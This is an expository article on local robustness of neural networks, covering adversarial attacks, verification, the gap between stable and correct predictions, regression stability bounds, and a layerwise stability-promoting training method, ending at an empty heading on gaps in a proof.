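# Local robustness and correct prediction in neural networks

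## What local robustness guarantees and what it leaves open

A neural network is a function with many adjustable parameters, which training sets by fitting the function to examples. It takes a list of numbers, such as the brightness of every pixel in a photograph, and returns another list of numbers. Very small changes to the input sometimes change the output a great deal. *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2018) traces much of the interest in this weakness to Szegedy and colleagues, who found pairs of images that look identical to a person but receive different labels from the same network. A network is locally robust at an input if it gives the same label to every input within a stated distance of it.

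Local robustness is useful because sensor noise and attackers can alter a network's inputs. It does not guarantee correct predictions, since a network can give the same wrong answer throughout a neighbourhood. If the network's answer at one input is correct, robustness ensures that its answers at neighbouring inputs are also correct, provided the correct answer is the same for all of them.

### Classifiers, regressors and distances

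A classifier assigns each input to one of a finite set of classes, and its answer is either right or wrong. A neural classifier usually computes a score for each class and chooses the class with the highest score. A regressor instead outputs a number, such as a temperature or a steering angle, and its error is the distance between that number and the target number.

Whether two inputs are "close" depends on how distance is measured. *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness* (Izza and Marques-Silva, 2023) lists the usual measures. The l1 norm adds up the absolute changes in all coordinates, the l2 norm is ordinary Euclidean length, and the l∞ norm is the largest absolute change in any single coordinate. Altering 100 pixels of an image by 0.01 each produces a change of size 1 in l1, 0.1 in l2 and 0.01 in l∞. The perturbation radius, ε, is the largest change considered in the chosen norm.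 Experiments on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, often use an l∞ radius of 8/255, or about 0.031 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1.

*On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, a paper from this year, gives a typical formal definition. For a network f and an input x, *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) requires that

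argmax f(x′) = argmax f(x) for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε,

where argmax picks out the class with the highest score. The correct label appears nowhere in this condition. Usage varies, though. Kwiatkowska and Zhang (2023), in *When to Trust AI*, put the true label y on the right-hand side, so that a wrong prediction can never count as robust. A few lines later they define the "maximal safe radius", the distance from x to the nearest change of label, and there the comparison is with the network's own prediction again. In what follows, local robustness always means the version without the true label.

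An adversarial example is an input within the radius that violates the property. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) start from an input that the classifier labels correctly and look for a nearby one that it labels differently. The two definitions are equivalent when the starting input is classified correctly.

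Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that a classifier labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs for which it gives the correct label at every point within the radius. Certified accuracy is the share for which this has been proved.

### How attacks and proofs measure robustness

A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers. If each can change by up to eight brightness steps in either direction, there are up to 17 to the power 3,072 altered images, too many to test individually. Researchers therefore bound robust accuracy from above and below.

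An attack searches for an adversarial example. The standard attack is projected gradient descent (PGD). *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) made it the basis of both testing and training. PGD starts at a random point within the radius and computes how the network's loss, a numerical penalty for wrong answers, changes with each coordinate of the input. It then moves every coordinate a small step in the direction that raises the loss, brings the result back inside the radius if it has moved outside, and repeats. In adversarial training, the network learns from the altered inputs that such an attack finds.

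A failed attack does not prove that a network is robust, since a better attack might succeed. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network classified 87.3% of unaltered test images correctly. Its accuracy was 56.1% under a one-step attack, 50.0% under seven-step PGD, and 45.8% under twenty-step PGD, although only the thoroughness of the search had changed between attacks.

Croce and Hein built AutoAttack to make such tests less dependent on the tester's skill. It combines two versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, a third attack that also uses gradients, and a fourth, Square Attack, that needs only the network's outputs. They ran it on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. In all but two cases it found a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported, and for 13 models the drop exceeded 10%. One cause of the inflated figures is very large network scores, which make the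 usual loss so flat that its computed gradient is zero in nearly every coordinate. PGD then has no direction to follow, and the network looks more robust than it is. Dividing all the scores by a constant restores the gradient without changing any of the network's decisions.

Formal verification aims to prove that no adversarial example exists. Kwiatkowska and Zhang describe a common method, bound propagation. Many networks contain units that replace negative numbers with zero, and the kink this creates in each unit's function means that exact analysis requires a lot of computation. The verifier instead encloses each kink between straight lines and carries the resulting upper and lower bounds from layer to layer. The final bounds on each class score hold for every input within the radius. If the lower bound for the correct class exceeds the upper bound for every other class, the proof is complete.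 If the bounds overlap, the network may still be robust, but the verifier returns "unknown". A complete verifier always gives a definite result but needs more computation. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on the latest round of an annual competition between verification tools. The organisers ran all the tools on standard hardware to compare their speed and the size of network they can handle.

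The true robust accuracy thus lies between the certified accuracy below it and the accuracy under attack above it.

### Stable and wrong

A classifier that ignores its input and always outputs "cat" is locally robust at every input for every radius, because changing the image never changes the label. A verifier could prove this immediately. Yet if there are ten equally common classes, the classifier is right 10% of the time. Zhang and Sun (2024) make the general point in *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* that a classifier with a single answer is completely consistent, but its accuracy can be as low as one divided by the number of classes.

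Training can produce a classifier that gives every input the same answer. Mądry and colleagues trained networks on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, starting with a very small network and repeatedly doubling its size. When they trained small networks against PGD attacks, the networks ended up predicting one fixed class for every image, even though ordinary training could have made them accurate. The small networks lacked the capacity to fit the digits and all their altered versions together, so they could obtain robustness only by giving a constant answer.

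Between the constant classifier and a perfect one, stability and correctness mix. Suppose a classifier faces 100 test inputs, and someone establishes for each whether the prediction is correct and whether it stays the same throughout the radius:

| | Correct | Wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | 60 | 8 | 68 |
| Not stable | 25 | 7 | 32 |
| Total | 85 | 15 | 100 |

Clean accuracy is 85% and clean error 15%. An input counts towards robust accuracy only if every point within the radius gets the correct label. The unaltered input is itself one of those points, so all 15 wrong predictions fail at once, and it does not matter that eight of them are stable. The 25 correct but unstable predictions fail too, because a small change takes them away from the correct label. That leaves 60. So

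robust error = clean error + share correct but unstable,

or 40 = 15 + 25. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, state this identity for two classes and call the last term the boundary error, since it counts correctly classified inputs that lie within ε of the classifier's decision boundary. For a classifier that always answers "positive" on data split evenly between two classes, they give a boundary error of 0 and a clean error of 1/2. Its robust error is therefore 1/2 as well, all of it plain error.

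The identity also helps interpret published figures. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network had a clean error of 12.7% and a robust error of at least 54.2% under the twenty-step attack. At least 41.5% of the test images were therefore classified correctly but unstable, so most of the network's robust error came from instability. The constant classifier's robust error comes entirely from wrong predictions on clean inputs, so making it more stable would not reduce that error.

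The 68% stability rate in the table implies nothing about correctness on its own. Together with the clean accuracy of 85%, it implies that at least 53 of the 100 inputs are both stable and correct, since 68 + 85 exceeds 100 by 53. To account for correctness, practitioners often test only the inputs that the network already classifies correctly. *Formal Verification of Local Robustness of a Classification Algorithm* (2025), a study of networks that detect anomalies in time series, divides the number of provably robust cases by the number of correctly classified ones. For the table above, that gives 60 out of 85, or about 71%. This rate describes only the correct predictions, so a thousand further mistakes would not change it.

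### Three readings of "robust"

Zhang and Sun separate three things that people mean when they call a classifier robust at an input x:

- Correctness throughout the neighbourhood: every input within the radius gets its own correct label.
- Consistency around a correct centre: x gets its correct label, and every input within the radius gets that label too.
- Bare consistency: every input within the radius gets the same label as x, right or wrong.

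Local robustness, as defined above, requires only that the prediction stay the same around an input, so a constant classifier is locally robust everywhere. Robust accuracy counts the inputs where the prediction is both consistent and correct. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) call a classifier "robust" in the first case and "astute" in the second. These terms are useful but not widely used.

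Diochnos and colleagues had earlier drawn much the same distinctions from the attacker's side. An attack that changes x to x′ can count as successful if the predicted label of x′ differs from the prediction at x, from the true label of x, or from the true label of x′. They prefer the third criterion because only it guarantees that the classifier is wrong at x′. The three criteria agree if the classifier is right at x and the true label does not change within the radius. Both assumptions are often reasonable for tiny changes in the brightness of a photograph.

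When the assumptions fail, the gap can be wide. Diochnos and colleagues study rules that output "true" when every bit on a certain list equals 1. If the true rule has two bits on its list and a learned rule has those two plus 18 superfluous ones, then on random strings of bits the true rule outputs "true" a quarter of the time and the learned rule almost never does. The learned rule is therefore wrong on about 25% of inputs. By their formula, it takes ten bit flips on average to change the learned rule's prediction. By their bound, it takes at most three on average to reach an input on which the rule errs. The learned rule is thus very robust if judged only by whether its prediction stays the same under small changes. The superfluous conditions cause both this stability and the errors, and the learning algorithm FIND-S tends to produce such overlong rules for many targets.

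A classifier can also be correct everywhere without being locally robust everywhere. Its label must change wherever the true label does, and a consistency test counts each change against it, even though an attacker has no errors to find.

Few papers measure correctness throughout the neighbourhood, even if that is what people care about. A practical reason, according to *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019), is that altered inputs usually come without labels. Researchers therefore use the original input's label and hope that it still applies. Zhang and Sun used a stricter measure, sampling neighbours of each test input and checking the network's prediction for each neighbour against that neighbour's own label. On FashionMNIST, a set of clothing images, a network with 73.78% certified accuracy scored 41.66% on this measure.

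### Why no useful classifier is locally robust everywhere

Requiring local robustness at every possible input, instead of only at test inputs, does not close the gap, because with a fixed radius only constant classifiers meet this requirement.

A classifier that is locally robust with radius ε at every point of the input space must give every input the same label. Images with brightness values between 0 and 1 fill a box, so the straight line between any two images a and b stays inside the input space. We can choose a finite sequence of points along this line, starting at a and ending at b, with each point at most ε from the one before. Because the classifier is locally robust at each point, the next point has the same label, so a and b do too.

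Even if the radius varies from point to point, only one label is possible in a connected space, meaning one that does not fall into separate pieces, as long as the radius stays above zero. Each input then has a small ball around it in which every input has the same label, so the set of all inputs with a given label is open in the mathematical sense. A connected space cannot be the union of two or more non-empty open sets that do not overlap. The result also holds for real images, which store brightness in steps of 1/255, because the walk still works once the radius is at least one step.

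Izza and Marques-Silva illustrate the result with a classifier that takes a single number as input. They trained it on the inputs 0, 0.3 and 0.4 from one class and 0.7 and 1 from the other. It classifies all five correctly and switches class at about 0.6946. At the input 1, it is locally robust for any radius up to 0.3. At 0.7, it is robust only for radii below about 0.0054, and at the switching point it is not robust for any radius.

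They conclude that efforts to certify robustness are futile and that reports of locally robust networks are necessarily mistaken. Their proof does not establish this. No input within 0.3 of 1 changes the label, and what happens at 0.6946, which is outside that range, does not affect this. Their argument does show that robustness at sampled inputs does not imply robustness everywhere. A classifier with more than one answer needs a boundary somewhere. The important question is whether that boundary can run through parts of the space where no real inputs lie, and Yang and colleagues prove that it can whenever the classes are far enough apart.

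Zhang and Sun apply the same reasoning to the true labels. If the correct label never changed within ε of any point in a connected space, every point would have the same label. So when researchers give an altered input the label of the original, they rely on an assumption that can hold near the data but not everywhere.

### What a margin adds in classification

For a single input, stability guarantees correctness if the prediction there is correct by a sufficient margin.

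The margin m at an input x is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class, so it is positive exactly when the prediction is correct. Suppose every class score is L-Lipschitz near x, which means that a change of size d in the input moves the score by at most L × d. Then the network still predicts the correct label of x after any change smaller than m/(2L).

This holds because a change of size d lowers the score of the correct class by at most Ld and raises the score of any rival by at most Ld. The gap between them was at least m, so it is now at least m − 2Ld, which is positive as long as d is smaller than m/(2L). If the Lipschitz bound holds only within some distance of x, the guarantee cannot extend beyond that distance.

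Suppose an image shows a cat, and the network's score is 6.0 for "cat", 4.4 for "dog" and lower for every other class. The margin is 1.6, so with L = 20 in the l∞ norm, the prediction cannot change for perturbations smaller than 1.6/40 = 0.04. This covers the usual CIFAR-10 radius of 0.031, where "cat" can fall no lower than 5.38 and "dog" can rise no higher than 5.02. With L = 40, the guaranteed radius shrinks to 0.02. At 0.031 the bounds then allow 4.76 for "cat" and 5.64 for "dog", so the prediction might change, but the bounds don't show that it does.

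Yang and colleagues prove a special case with a margin of 2 and L = 1/r, for which the formula gives a radius of exactly r. (In their version the lowest score wins, which changes nothing of substance.)

Now suppose the image shows a dog and the scores are the same. The margin for the correct class is −1.6, so the result no longer guarantees a correct prediction. The calculation still works with the predicted class in place of the correct one, because stability doesn't depend on whether the prediction is right. It proves that the network outputs "cat" for every change smaller than 0.04, so no change that small will produce the right label.

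A small Lipschitz constant L means little on its own for the same reason. The constant classifier can have L = 0. Multiplying all of a network's scores by 100 also multiplies L and the margin m by 100, but it changes no decision or guaranteed radius. Only the ratio m/L matters, and computing m requires the correct label.

### The same question for numerical outputs

A regressor has no label to preserve, so its stability must be defined by a limit on how much its output changes. *Neural Network Verification for Gliding Drone Control* (2025) compares two such definitions. The standard form requires the output to change by at most δ for every input within ε of the original input. The Lipschitz form limits the output change to L times the input change. When L = δ/ε, the Lipschitz form is stricter. It implies the standard form and also rules out a sudden jump of size δ between two almost identical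 inputs, which the standard form allows.

The tolerance δ also makes it reasonable to require stability everywhere. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026) aims to verify this property, which it calls (ε, δ)-global robustness and defines over pairs of inputs instead of around a single reference input. The walk from a to b no longer forces a constant answer, because the output may change by up to δ at each step of size ε. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 2, a regressor's output can still change by 20 over a distance of 1.

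How much does stability reveal about the error? Let x and x′ be two similar inputs with targets c and c′, and let the outputs f(x) and f(x′) differ by at most δ. The triangle inequality, by which a detour is never shorter than the direct route, applies twice on the way from f(x′) to c′ by way of f(x) and c:

|f(x′) − c′| ≤ |f(x) − c| + |f(x′) − f(x)| + |c − c′|.

The error at a nearby input x′ is at most the error at x plus the changes in output and target between the two. Suppose a model's temperature estimate is off by 1 degree at x. If its output changes by at most 2 degrees between x and x′, and the true temperature by at most half a degree, the error at x′ is at most 3.5 degrees. A proof of stability establishes only the 2-degree limit. The 1-degree error comes from a measurement at x, and the half-degree limit from knowledge of how temperature behaves. If either is missing, the proof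 sets no upper limit on the error at x′, however small δ is.

The same inequality also yields a lower limit, this time on the way from c to c′ by way of the two outputs:

|c − c′| ≤ |c − f(x)| + |f(x) − f(x′)| + |f(x′) − c′|.

The middle term is at most δ, so the two errors must add up to at least |c − c′| − δ. They cannot both be smaller than half of that, and one of them is therefore at least

(|c − c′| − δ)/2.

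If the targets are 20 and 30 and the outputs may differ by at most δ = 2, the errors add up to at least 8, so at least one is 4 or more. Outputs of 24 and 26 give errors of exactly 4 each, so the bound cannot be improved. Requiring more stability raises the minimum error. With δ = 0, the best common output is 25, which is off by 5 for both targets. With δ = 10, the bound falls to zero and both predictions can be exact.

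This calculation does not depend on the network's size, its training method or the amount of data. When similar inputs have very different targets, a stable regressor must be wrong about at least one of them. In classification, if two inputs within ε of each other have different correct labels, a classifier that is locally robust at either one gives both the same label and so misclassifies at least one. Zhang and Sun use this conflict to derive an upper limit on certified accuracy.

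## Whether stable predictions are more often correct

Stable predictions can be wrong, but they might still be right more often than unstable ones. In the hypothetical table above, 60 of the 68 stable predictions were correct (88%), compared with 25 of the 32 unstable ones (78%). If real classifiers show a similar gap, a stability test could help users decide which predictions to trust, because the test does not require the correct label.

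### From a stability test to a probability

Bayes' rule gives the strength of such evidence. If the odds are the number of correct predictions for every wrong one, then

odds after a pass = odds before × (share of correct predictions that pass ÷ share of wrong predictions that pass).

In an invented example, a classifier is right on 90% of inputs, and 80% of its correct predictions pass a stability test, compared with 30% of its wrong ones. Out of 1,000 predictions, 720 correct ones and 30 wrong ones pass, so 96% of the predictions that pass are correct. Of the 250 that fail, 180 are correct, or 72%.

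How a pass changes the probability that a prediction is correct depends on the ratio of the pass rates for correct and wrong predictions. If 80% of both passed, a pass would leave the probability at 90%. If 90% of the wrong predictions passed instead, a pass would lower it to about 89%. Proving that one prediction is stable does not reveal this ratio. Estimating it requires labelled examples of both correct and wrong predictions, on inputs similar to those the network will receive in use.

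### Radii of correct and wrong predictions

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2020) made this comparison on small image classifiers in *Input Validation for Neural Networks via Runtime Local Robustness Verification*. For each input, they computed the robustness radius, the largest l∞ distance within which the network's label stays the same. They found it by binary search, using a verifier to check whether the label is constant within each trial radius.

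Exact verification took 11 seconds per query on a network of about 100 neurons, too slow for a check on every incoming image. Liu and colleagues therefore switched to an incomplete verifier, which can underestimate the radius. On that network it took less than a second per query, and its non-zero estimates were between 44% and 100% of the exact values. Three of their networks gave these average estimates:

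| Network | Clean accuracy | Mean radius, correct inputs | Mean radius, wrong inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 95.82% | 0.0227 | 0.0056 |
| MNIST, convolutional | 98.62% | 0.0175 | 0.0064 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 73.66% | 0.0017 | 0.0009 |

Correctly classified inputs had a larger average than misclassified ones in all 34 networks they trained. Each average covers only ten inputs, but for the convolutional MNIST network they also examined 100 correctly classified and 100 misclassified inputs.

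They then rejected every input whose radius fell below a threshold. On the convolutional MNIST network, a threshold of 0.01 rejected 75% of the wrong predictions and 3% of the correct ones. On a second, random sample, the figures were 80% and 4%.

Of the 10,000 MNIST test images, the network classifies 9,862 correctly and 138 wrongly. With the first pair of rates, about 9,566 correct and 35 wrong predictions remain, so accuracy rises from 98.62% on all images to about 99.6% on the accepted ones. Roughly 400 images are rejected, nearly 300 of which the network had classified correctly. The error rate among rejected images is about 26%, compared with 1.4% for the whole test set.

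With a threshold of 0.006, the test rejected about half of the wrong predictions and none of the correct ones in either sample. At 0.016, it rejected every wrong prediction but also about a quarter of the correct ones. Each network needs its own threshold, since 0.01 would reject most of the CIFAR-10 network's correct predictions.

Running fast checks first can reduce the computation needed for exact verification. *A Cascade of Checkers for Run-Time Certification of Local Robustness* proposes using an exact checker only when faster approximate ones are inconclusive, which was rare in its two case studies.

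### How radii vary between inputs, networks and classes

Bosman, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*, studied the whole distribution of radii instead of only the average. They used complete verifiers on 12 fully connected MNIST networks, with the first 100 training and first 100 test images. For each correctly classified image, they searched a grid of 200 radii from 0.001 to 0.399 for the largest that a verifier could prove safe.

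The search tests two radii at the same time. A network that is robust at the larger radius is also robust at the smaller one, and an adversarial example within the smaller radius also lies within the larger, so the result at one radius can make the other query unnecessary. Even so, the search averaged nearly two hours per training image.

For 11 of the 12 networks, the radii were consistent with a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the radius follows a bell curve. In such a distribution, most images have modest radii and a few have much larger ones. Liu and colleagues had instead found the radii consistent with a normal distribution in 25 of their 34 networks. The shape remains uncertain, because a sample of about 100 images may be too small to reveal departures from either curve. When Bosman and colleagues repeated the test with 400 images per network, the results no longer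 supported a log-normal distribution. They attribute this to the test, which becomes very strict on large samples.

Such a distribution shows what share of correct predictions would pass at any threshold. Applying Bayes' rule also requires the pass rate of wrong predictions, which can't be calculated from these distributions because they leave out misclassified images.

Within one network, a prediction with a larger radius may be more trustworthy, but a network with a larger mean radius is not necessarily more accurate than another. The least accurate network, which classified 75.7% of test images correctly, had the smallest mean radius on those images, 0.027. But the second least accurate, at 94.1%, had the largest, 0.068, while the two most accurate, at 99.6% and 99.5%, had means of 0.038 and 0.034. Adversarial training with PGD raised the mean radius of the 94.1% network from about 0.07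 to 0.29, and its accuracy fell to 78.2%.

An image's radius also depends on which network classifies it. The rank correlation of radii between pairs of networks averaged 0.39 on test images, where 1 would mean that the images have the same order in both networks.

Radii can also differ between classes. Bosman, Münz and colleagues treat these differences as a question of fairness and compute a separate distribution of radii for each MNIST class. If correctly classified images of one digit tend to have small radii, a single threshold for all classes rejects more of them. Unbalanced training data can make a network much more robust to noise on one class than on the others, so an input wrongly assigned to that class could have a large radius.

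All these distributions come from small networks. On a CIFAR-10 network trained with PGD, Bosman and colleagues obtained no answer to any query for 62% of the test images.

### Input noise and squared error

For regression, Levene and Harris (2026), in *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs*, measure how much noise raises the error. They add Gaussian noise to the inputs of a trained network f. Its standard deviation is σ times that of the input feature, so σ = 0.1 means noise a tenth as large as the feature's natural spread. They then compute the mean squared error against the true targets y,

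MSE_ε = (1/n) Σ (yᵢ − f(xᵢ + ε))²,

where ε stands for the noise. They repeat this with fresh noise many times. Their measure θ is the smallest value that the error stays at or below with a probability of at least 95%. A smaller θ counts as more robust.

Because the targets appear in the formula, θ combines inaccuracy with instability. Expanding the square separates the two. If the noise does not shift the average output at any input, then

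expected noisy error = ordinary error + mean squared change in output.

Levene and Harris also define the last term as a separate quantity, which does not include the targets. For a constant regressor, this term is zero and θ equals the ordinary error, however large that error is.

They tested one network on each of five data sets. For the three classification tasks they used the Brier score, the squared gap between the predicted probabilities and the correct answer, scaled so that the worst possible score is 1. With noise on all numeric features, the results were:

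| Data set | Error without noise | σ at which θ is twice that error |
|---|---|---|
| US cancer death rate by year | 10.19 | 0.055 |
| Flu vaccination rates in 31 countries | 12.82 | 0.073 |
| MNIST | 0.0137 | 0.153 |
| Breast cancer diagnosis | 0.0203 | 0.303 |
| Heart disease diagnosis | 0.1059 | not reached by σ = 1 |

The first network predicts cancer deaths per 100,000 people from the calendar year. Its typical error is about 3.2 deaths, and noise of roughly half a year is enough to double θ. Both regression sets have only 31 points, and Levene and Harris tested the networks on the points they had trained them on. The errors without noise may therefore understate the errors on new data.

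The heart disease network was the least accurate of the classifiers, at 85.3%, but noise affected it the least in relative terms. At σ = 1, its θ was only 1.94 times its error without noise. The θ of the MNIST network, which is 97.9% accurate, doubled at σ = 0.153, but the doubled value was about 0.027, roughly a quarter of the heart disease network's error without noise.

Levene and Harris also rank the data sets by the shape of the curve that relates θ to σ, after rescaling every curve to run from 0 to 1. Cancer deaths rank first and MNIST last. But θ doubles at a lower noise level on cancer deaths than on any other data set, and the fitted curve for cancer deaths levels off at about 242 times the ordinary error. Rescaling removes this height, so the ranking is a poor guide to the size of the errors. θ also cannot be used to identify which individual predictions to trust, because it averages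 over the whole data set.

### Why passing a random-noise test is weak evidence

Testing a prediction against random noise takes much less computation than testing it against worst-case changes, but in high dimensions almost every prediction may pass. Kůrková (2026), in *Robustness of Deep ReLU Networks to Misclassification of High-Dimensional Data*, proves a lower limit on the pass rate. The theorem covers fully connected two-class networks with ReLU hidden units, which replace negative numbers with zero. It does not extend to convolutional networks.

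Such a network divides the input space into regions with flat faces, and the predicted class is constant within each region. Let a be the distance from an input x to the nearest face, d the number of input dimensions and n the number of units. If ξ is a step of length r in a random direction, then

P[f(x + ξ) = f(x)] ≥ 1 − n·exp(−a²d/(2r²)).

The proof first bounds the chance that a random step crosses a single face. To cross it, the step must move at least the distance a perpendicular to the face. A random step spreads its length r over all d directions, so it typically moves only about r/√d in any one of them. The chance of crossing the face is at most exp(−a²d/(2r²)). Each region has at most n faces, so the chance of crossing at least one of them is at most n·exp(−a²d/(2r²)).

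For an image with 3,072 numbers, a network with 10,000 units, a = 0.1 and r = 1, the exponential is about 0.0000002, so the label stays the same for at least 99.8% of random steps. But if the nearest face separates the two classes, a step of just over 0.1 in the right direction changes the label.

The bound applies to all inputs except those exactly on a face, which have zero volume, but it is not always useful. With a = 0.05 in the same example, the formula gives a negative number, so the bound guarantees nothing. The limit rises quickly with dimension only if a does not shrink too much as inputs and networks grow.

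Kůrková sometimes describes the unchanged inputs as correctly classified, but the formula compares the network's answers only with its own answer at x. The theorem also holds for networks with random, untrained weights, whose predictions are no better than guesses. In the illustrative example above, suppose that 99.8% of correct predictions and 99% of wrong ones pass a random-noise test. A pass would then raise the probability that a prediction is correct from 90% to only 90.1%. A failure would lower it to about 64%, but fewer than 3 inputs in 1,000 would fail.

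Experiments show the same contrast between random and deliberate changes. Sutton (2024) reports in *Can we certify adversarial robustness for classifiers learning high dimensional data?* that 4 of 2,000 random changes to a picture of an aeroplane altered its label, as did 83 of 2,000 larger random changes to a picture of a cat. *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers* (2023) reports that standard image networks can withstand large random noise while small adversarial changes still make them misclassify images. Higher dimension can even have opposite effects on the two kinds of change. Gao, Lu and colleagues (2026) show in *Feature compression is the root cause of adversarial fragility in neural networks* that the smallest change that alters a network's label can shrink as the dimension grows.

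### Wrong predictions with large radii

The robustness radius is based on worst-case changes to the input, so it can separate correct from wrong predictions in cases where testing with random noise cannot. The radius fails to separate them when wrong predictions lie far from a decision boundary.

Adversarial examples show how this can happen. Some attacks look for the smallest change that alters the label, so the resulting input lies just past the boundary and has a small radius. Liu and colleagues' threshold of 0.01 rejected every such example on the convolutional MNIST network. A one-step attack of fixed size can move the input deeper into the wrong class. On the CIFAR-10 network in the table, images altered by this attack had a mean radius of 0.0017, the same as correctly classified images. On a version with a different type of unit, their mean radius was 0.0029, compared with 0.0025 for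 correctly classified images. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who knows the threshold can deliberately aim for a large radius.

Inputs far from the training data can also have large radii without any attack. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (2018) describes a related problem. Along a straight line away from the data, a ReLU network has finitely many kinks, and beyond the last one every class score changes at a constant rate. Unless the two leading scores change at the same rate, the gap between them grows in proportion to the distance. The network's Lipschitz constant L stays fixed, so the radius guaranteed by the margin result, gap/(2L), grows without limit.

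An input far enough from the data therefore passes any radius threshold, even if it belongs to none of the classes. Liu and colleagues left such inputs out of their comparison, so their rejection rates do not cover these cases. Images can lie only so far from the data because their pixel values are between 0 and 1, but a sensor reading without a fixed range can be any distance away.

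## A network trained layer by layer for stability

In most of the comparisons so far, researchers trained a network to be accurate and measured its stability afterwards. Training can also aim for stability directly. In *An Adaptive and Stability-Promoting Layerwise Training Approach for Sparse Deep Neural Network*, Krishnanunni and Bui-Thanh (2022) build a network one layer at a time and penalise each layer for giving different outputs to similar inputs. A single number sets the strength of the penalty, so one can see how the predictions change as the penalty rises from zero to its maximum.

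### How the network grows

The network is a residual network, or ResNet, in which each layer adds a correction to the numbers it receives. (These corrections have nothing to do with residuals in the sense of targets minus predictions.) If y is the list of numbers, or features, that reaches a layer, the layer passes on

y + h(Wy + b),

where W and b are adjustable weights and biases and h is a fixed non-linear function. The experiments use ELU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and compresses negative ones. An output layer turns the last features into a prediction.

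Training follows a procedure called Algorithm 2.1:

1. Train a network with two hidden layers and an output layer.
2. Add a hidden layer whose weights and biases are all zero. Because h(0) = 0, this layer at first passes its input on unchanged, so the predictions stay as they were.
3. Freeze the earlier hidden layers, and train only the new layer and the output layer.
4. Set very small weights in the new layer to zero.
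5. Return to step 2, unless the training loss has almost stopped falling or the loss on validation data, labelled examples held back from training, has stopped improving.

Each round of training minimises

data error + α × sparsity penalty + γ × Φ.

The data error compares predictions with targets. The sparsity penalty sums the absolute values of the layer's weights, which drives unneeded weights towards zero. Φ is the stability penalty, a form of manifold regularization, which is named after the assumption that realistic inputs lie on a manifold, a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than the space around it. When the problem obeys a known physical equation, another term, with weight τ, penalises violations of that equation.

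### The stability penalty and its clusters

The penalty sorts the training inputs into K clusters and compares the layer's outputs within each one:

Φ = Σₚ (βₚ/mₚ²) Σ ‖y(xᵢ) − y(xⱼ)‖².

The inner sum runs over all pairs of inputs in cluster p, mₚ is the number of inputs in that cluster, and y(x) is the output of the layer being trained. The experiments set every βₚ to 1, so each cluster adds twice the variance of its outputs to the penalty. If a cluster's three inputs produce the outputs 1, 2 and 6, their variance is 14/3 and the cluster adds 28/3.

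For classification, each class is a cluster, so all handwritten 3s belong together, however different they look. For regression, the K-means algorithm forms the clusters. It assigns each input to the nearest of K centres, moves each centre to the average of its inputs, and repeats. On a data set of Boston house prices, Krishnanunni and Bui-Thanh used five clusters based on the input features alone.

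In classification, the labels determine which inputs should have similar outputs, but the penalty does nothing to keep the classes apart, so a layer that maps 3s and 8s to the same point incurs no penalty. In regression, inputs are grouped without using the targets, so the penalty pulls together the outputs for two houses with similar features even if their prices are very different.

### What ε–δ stability means

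Krishnanunni and Bui-Thanh define stability as a property of a training algorithm that has an adjustable setting, here γ. The algorithm is "ε–δ stability promoting" if every cluster p has a limit δₚ(γ) that meets three conditions:

- The trained function f satisfies ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ δₚ(γ) for all x and x′ in the cluster.
- The limit changes continuously with γ.
- At the highest γ the limit equals ε, and at the lowest γ it is larger than ε.

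By the intermediate value theorem, for each limit between these two extremes there is then some γ that achieves it. Here ε is the lowest limit the algorithm can reach, not a perturbation radius. Inputs count as similar if they are in the same cluster, however far apart they are.

Their Proposition 3.9 concerns a single layer. To give γ a maximum, they multiply every term of the loss except Φ by (γmax − γ), so that only the stability penalty remains at γ = γmax. The proposition assumes that

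- the training inputs in each cluster are independent draws from a distribution on a closed and bounded set;
- a rescaling step puts every feature between −M and 0, and h is ELU, ReLU or one of two close relatives;
- for every γ, exactly one choice of weights minimises the loss.

It concludes that, for any chosen ξ between 0 and 1, the squared output difference within a cluster is at most

(the cluster's contribution to Φ)/ξ + ε

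for all pairs x and x′, with a probability of at least 1 − ξ − e. The term e shrinks towards zero as the number of training inputs in the cluster grows.

Corollary 3.11 extends the result to the whole network. It assumes unlimited training inputs in every cluster, a Lipschitz activation function, and a penalty weight that changes by a constant factor κ from one layer to the next. The lowest limit is then zero, and the probability is at least 1 minus the sum of the ξ values for all penalised layers. With ten such layers and ξ = 0.05 for each, the guaranteed probability is only 50%. Lowering ξ to 0.005 raises it to 95%, but makes the limit on each layer's squared difference ten times as large.

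### Maximum stability leaves a constant

The proof also describes the network at γ = γmax. Take ReLU and set W = −I and b = 0, where I is the identity matrix. Every feature y is negative or zero after the rescaling, so −y is positive or zero and ReLU leaves it unchanged. The layer's output is

y + h(−y) = y − y = 0.

All inputs now give the same output, a list of zeros, and Φ is zero. The correction has cancelled the features it was supposed to improve, and no later layer can recover them. The output layer therefore predicts the same price for every house and the same label for every digit.

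The network is perfectly stable here because it discards the input and all the information it contains about the target. Krishnanunni and Bui-Thanh use this zero function to show that the limit can reach its minimum. They do not recommend it as a predictor. They choose γ using the validation loss, which depends on the correct targets.

This collapse can also happen without the rescaling step. The experiments omitted that step because it took extra computation and did not improve the results. Without rescaling, some features can be positive, but a bias b at least as large as the largest feature keeps −y + b from being negative. The output is then the constant y + (−y + b) = b for every input.

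### Gaps in the proof

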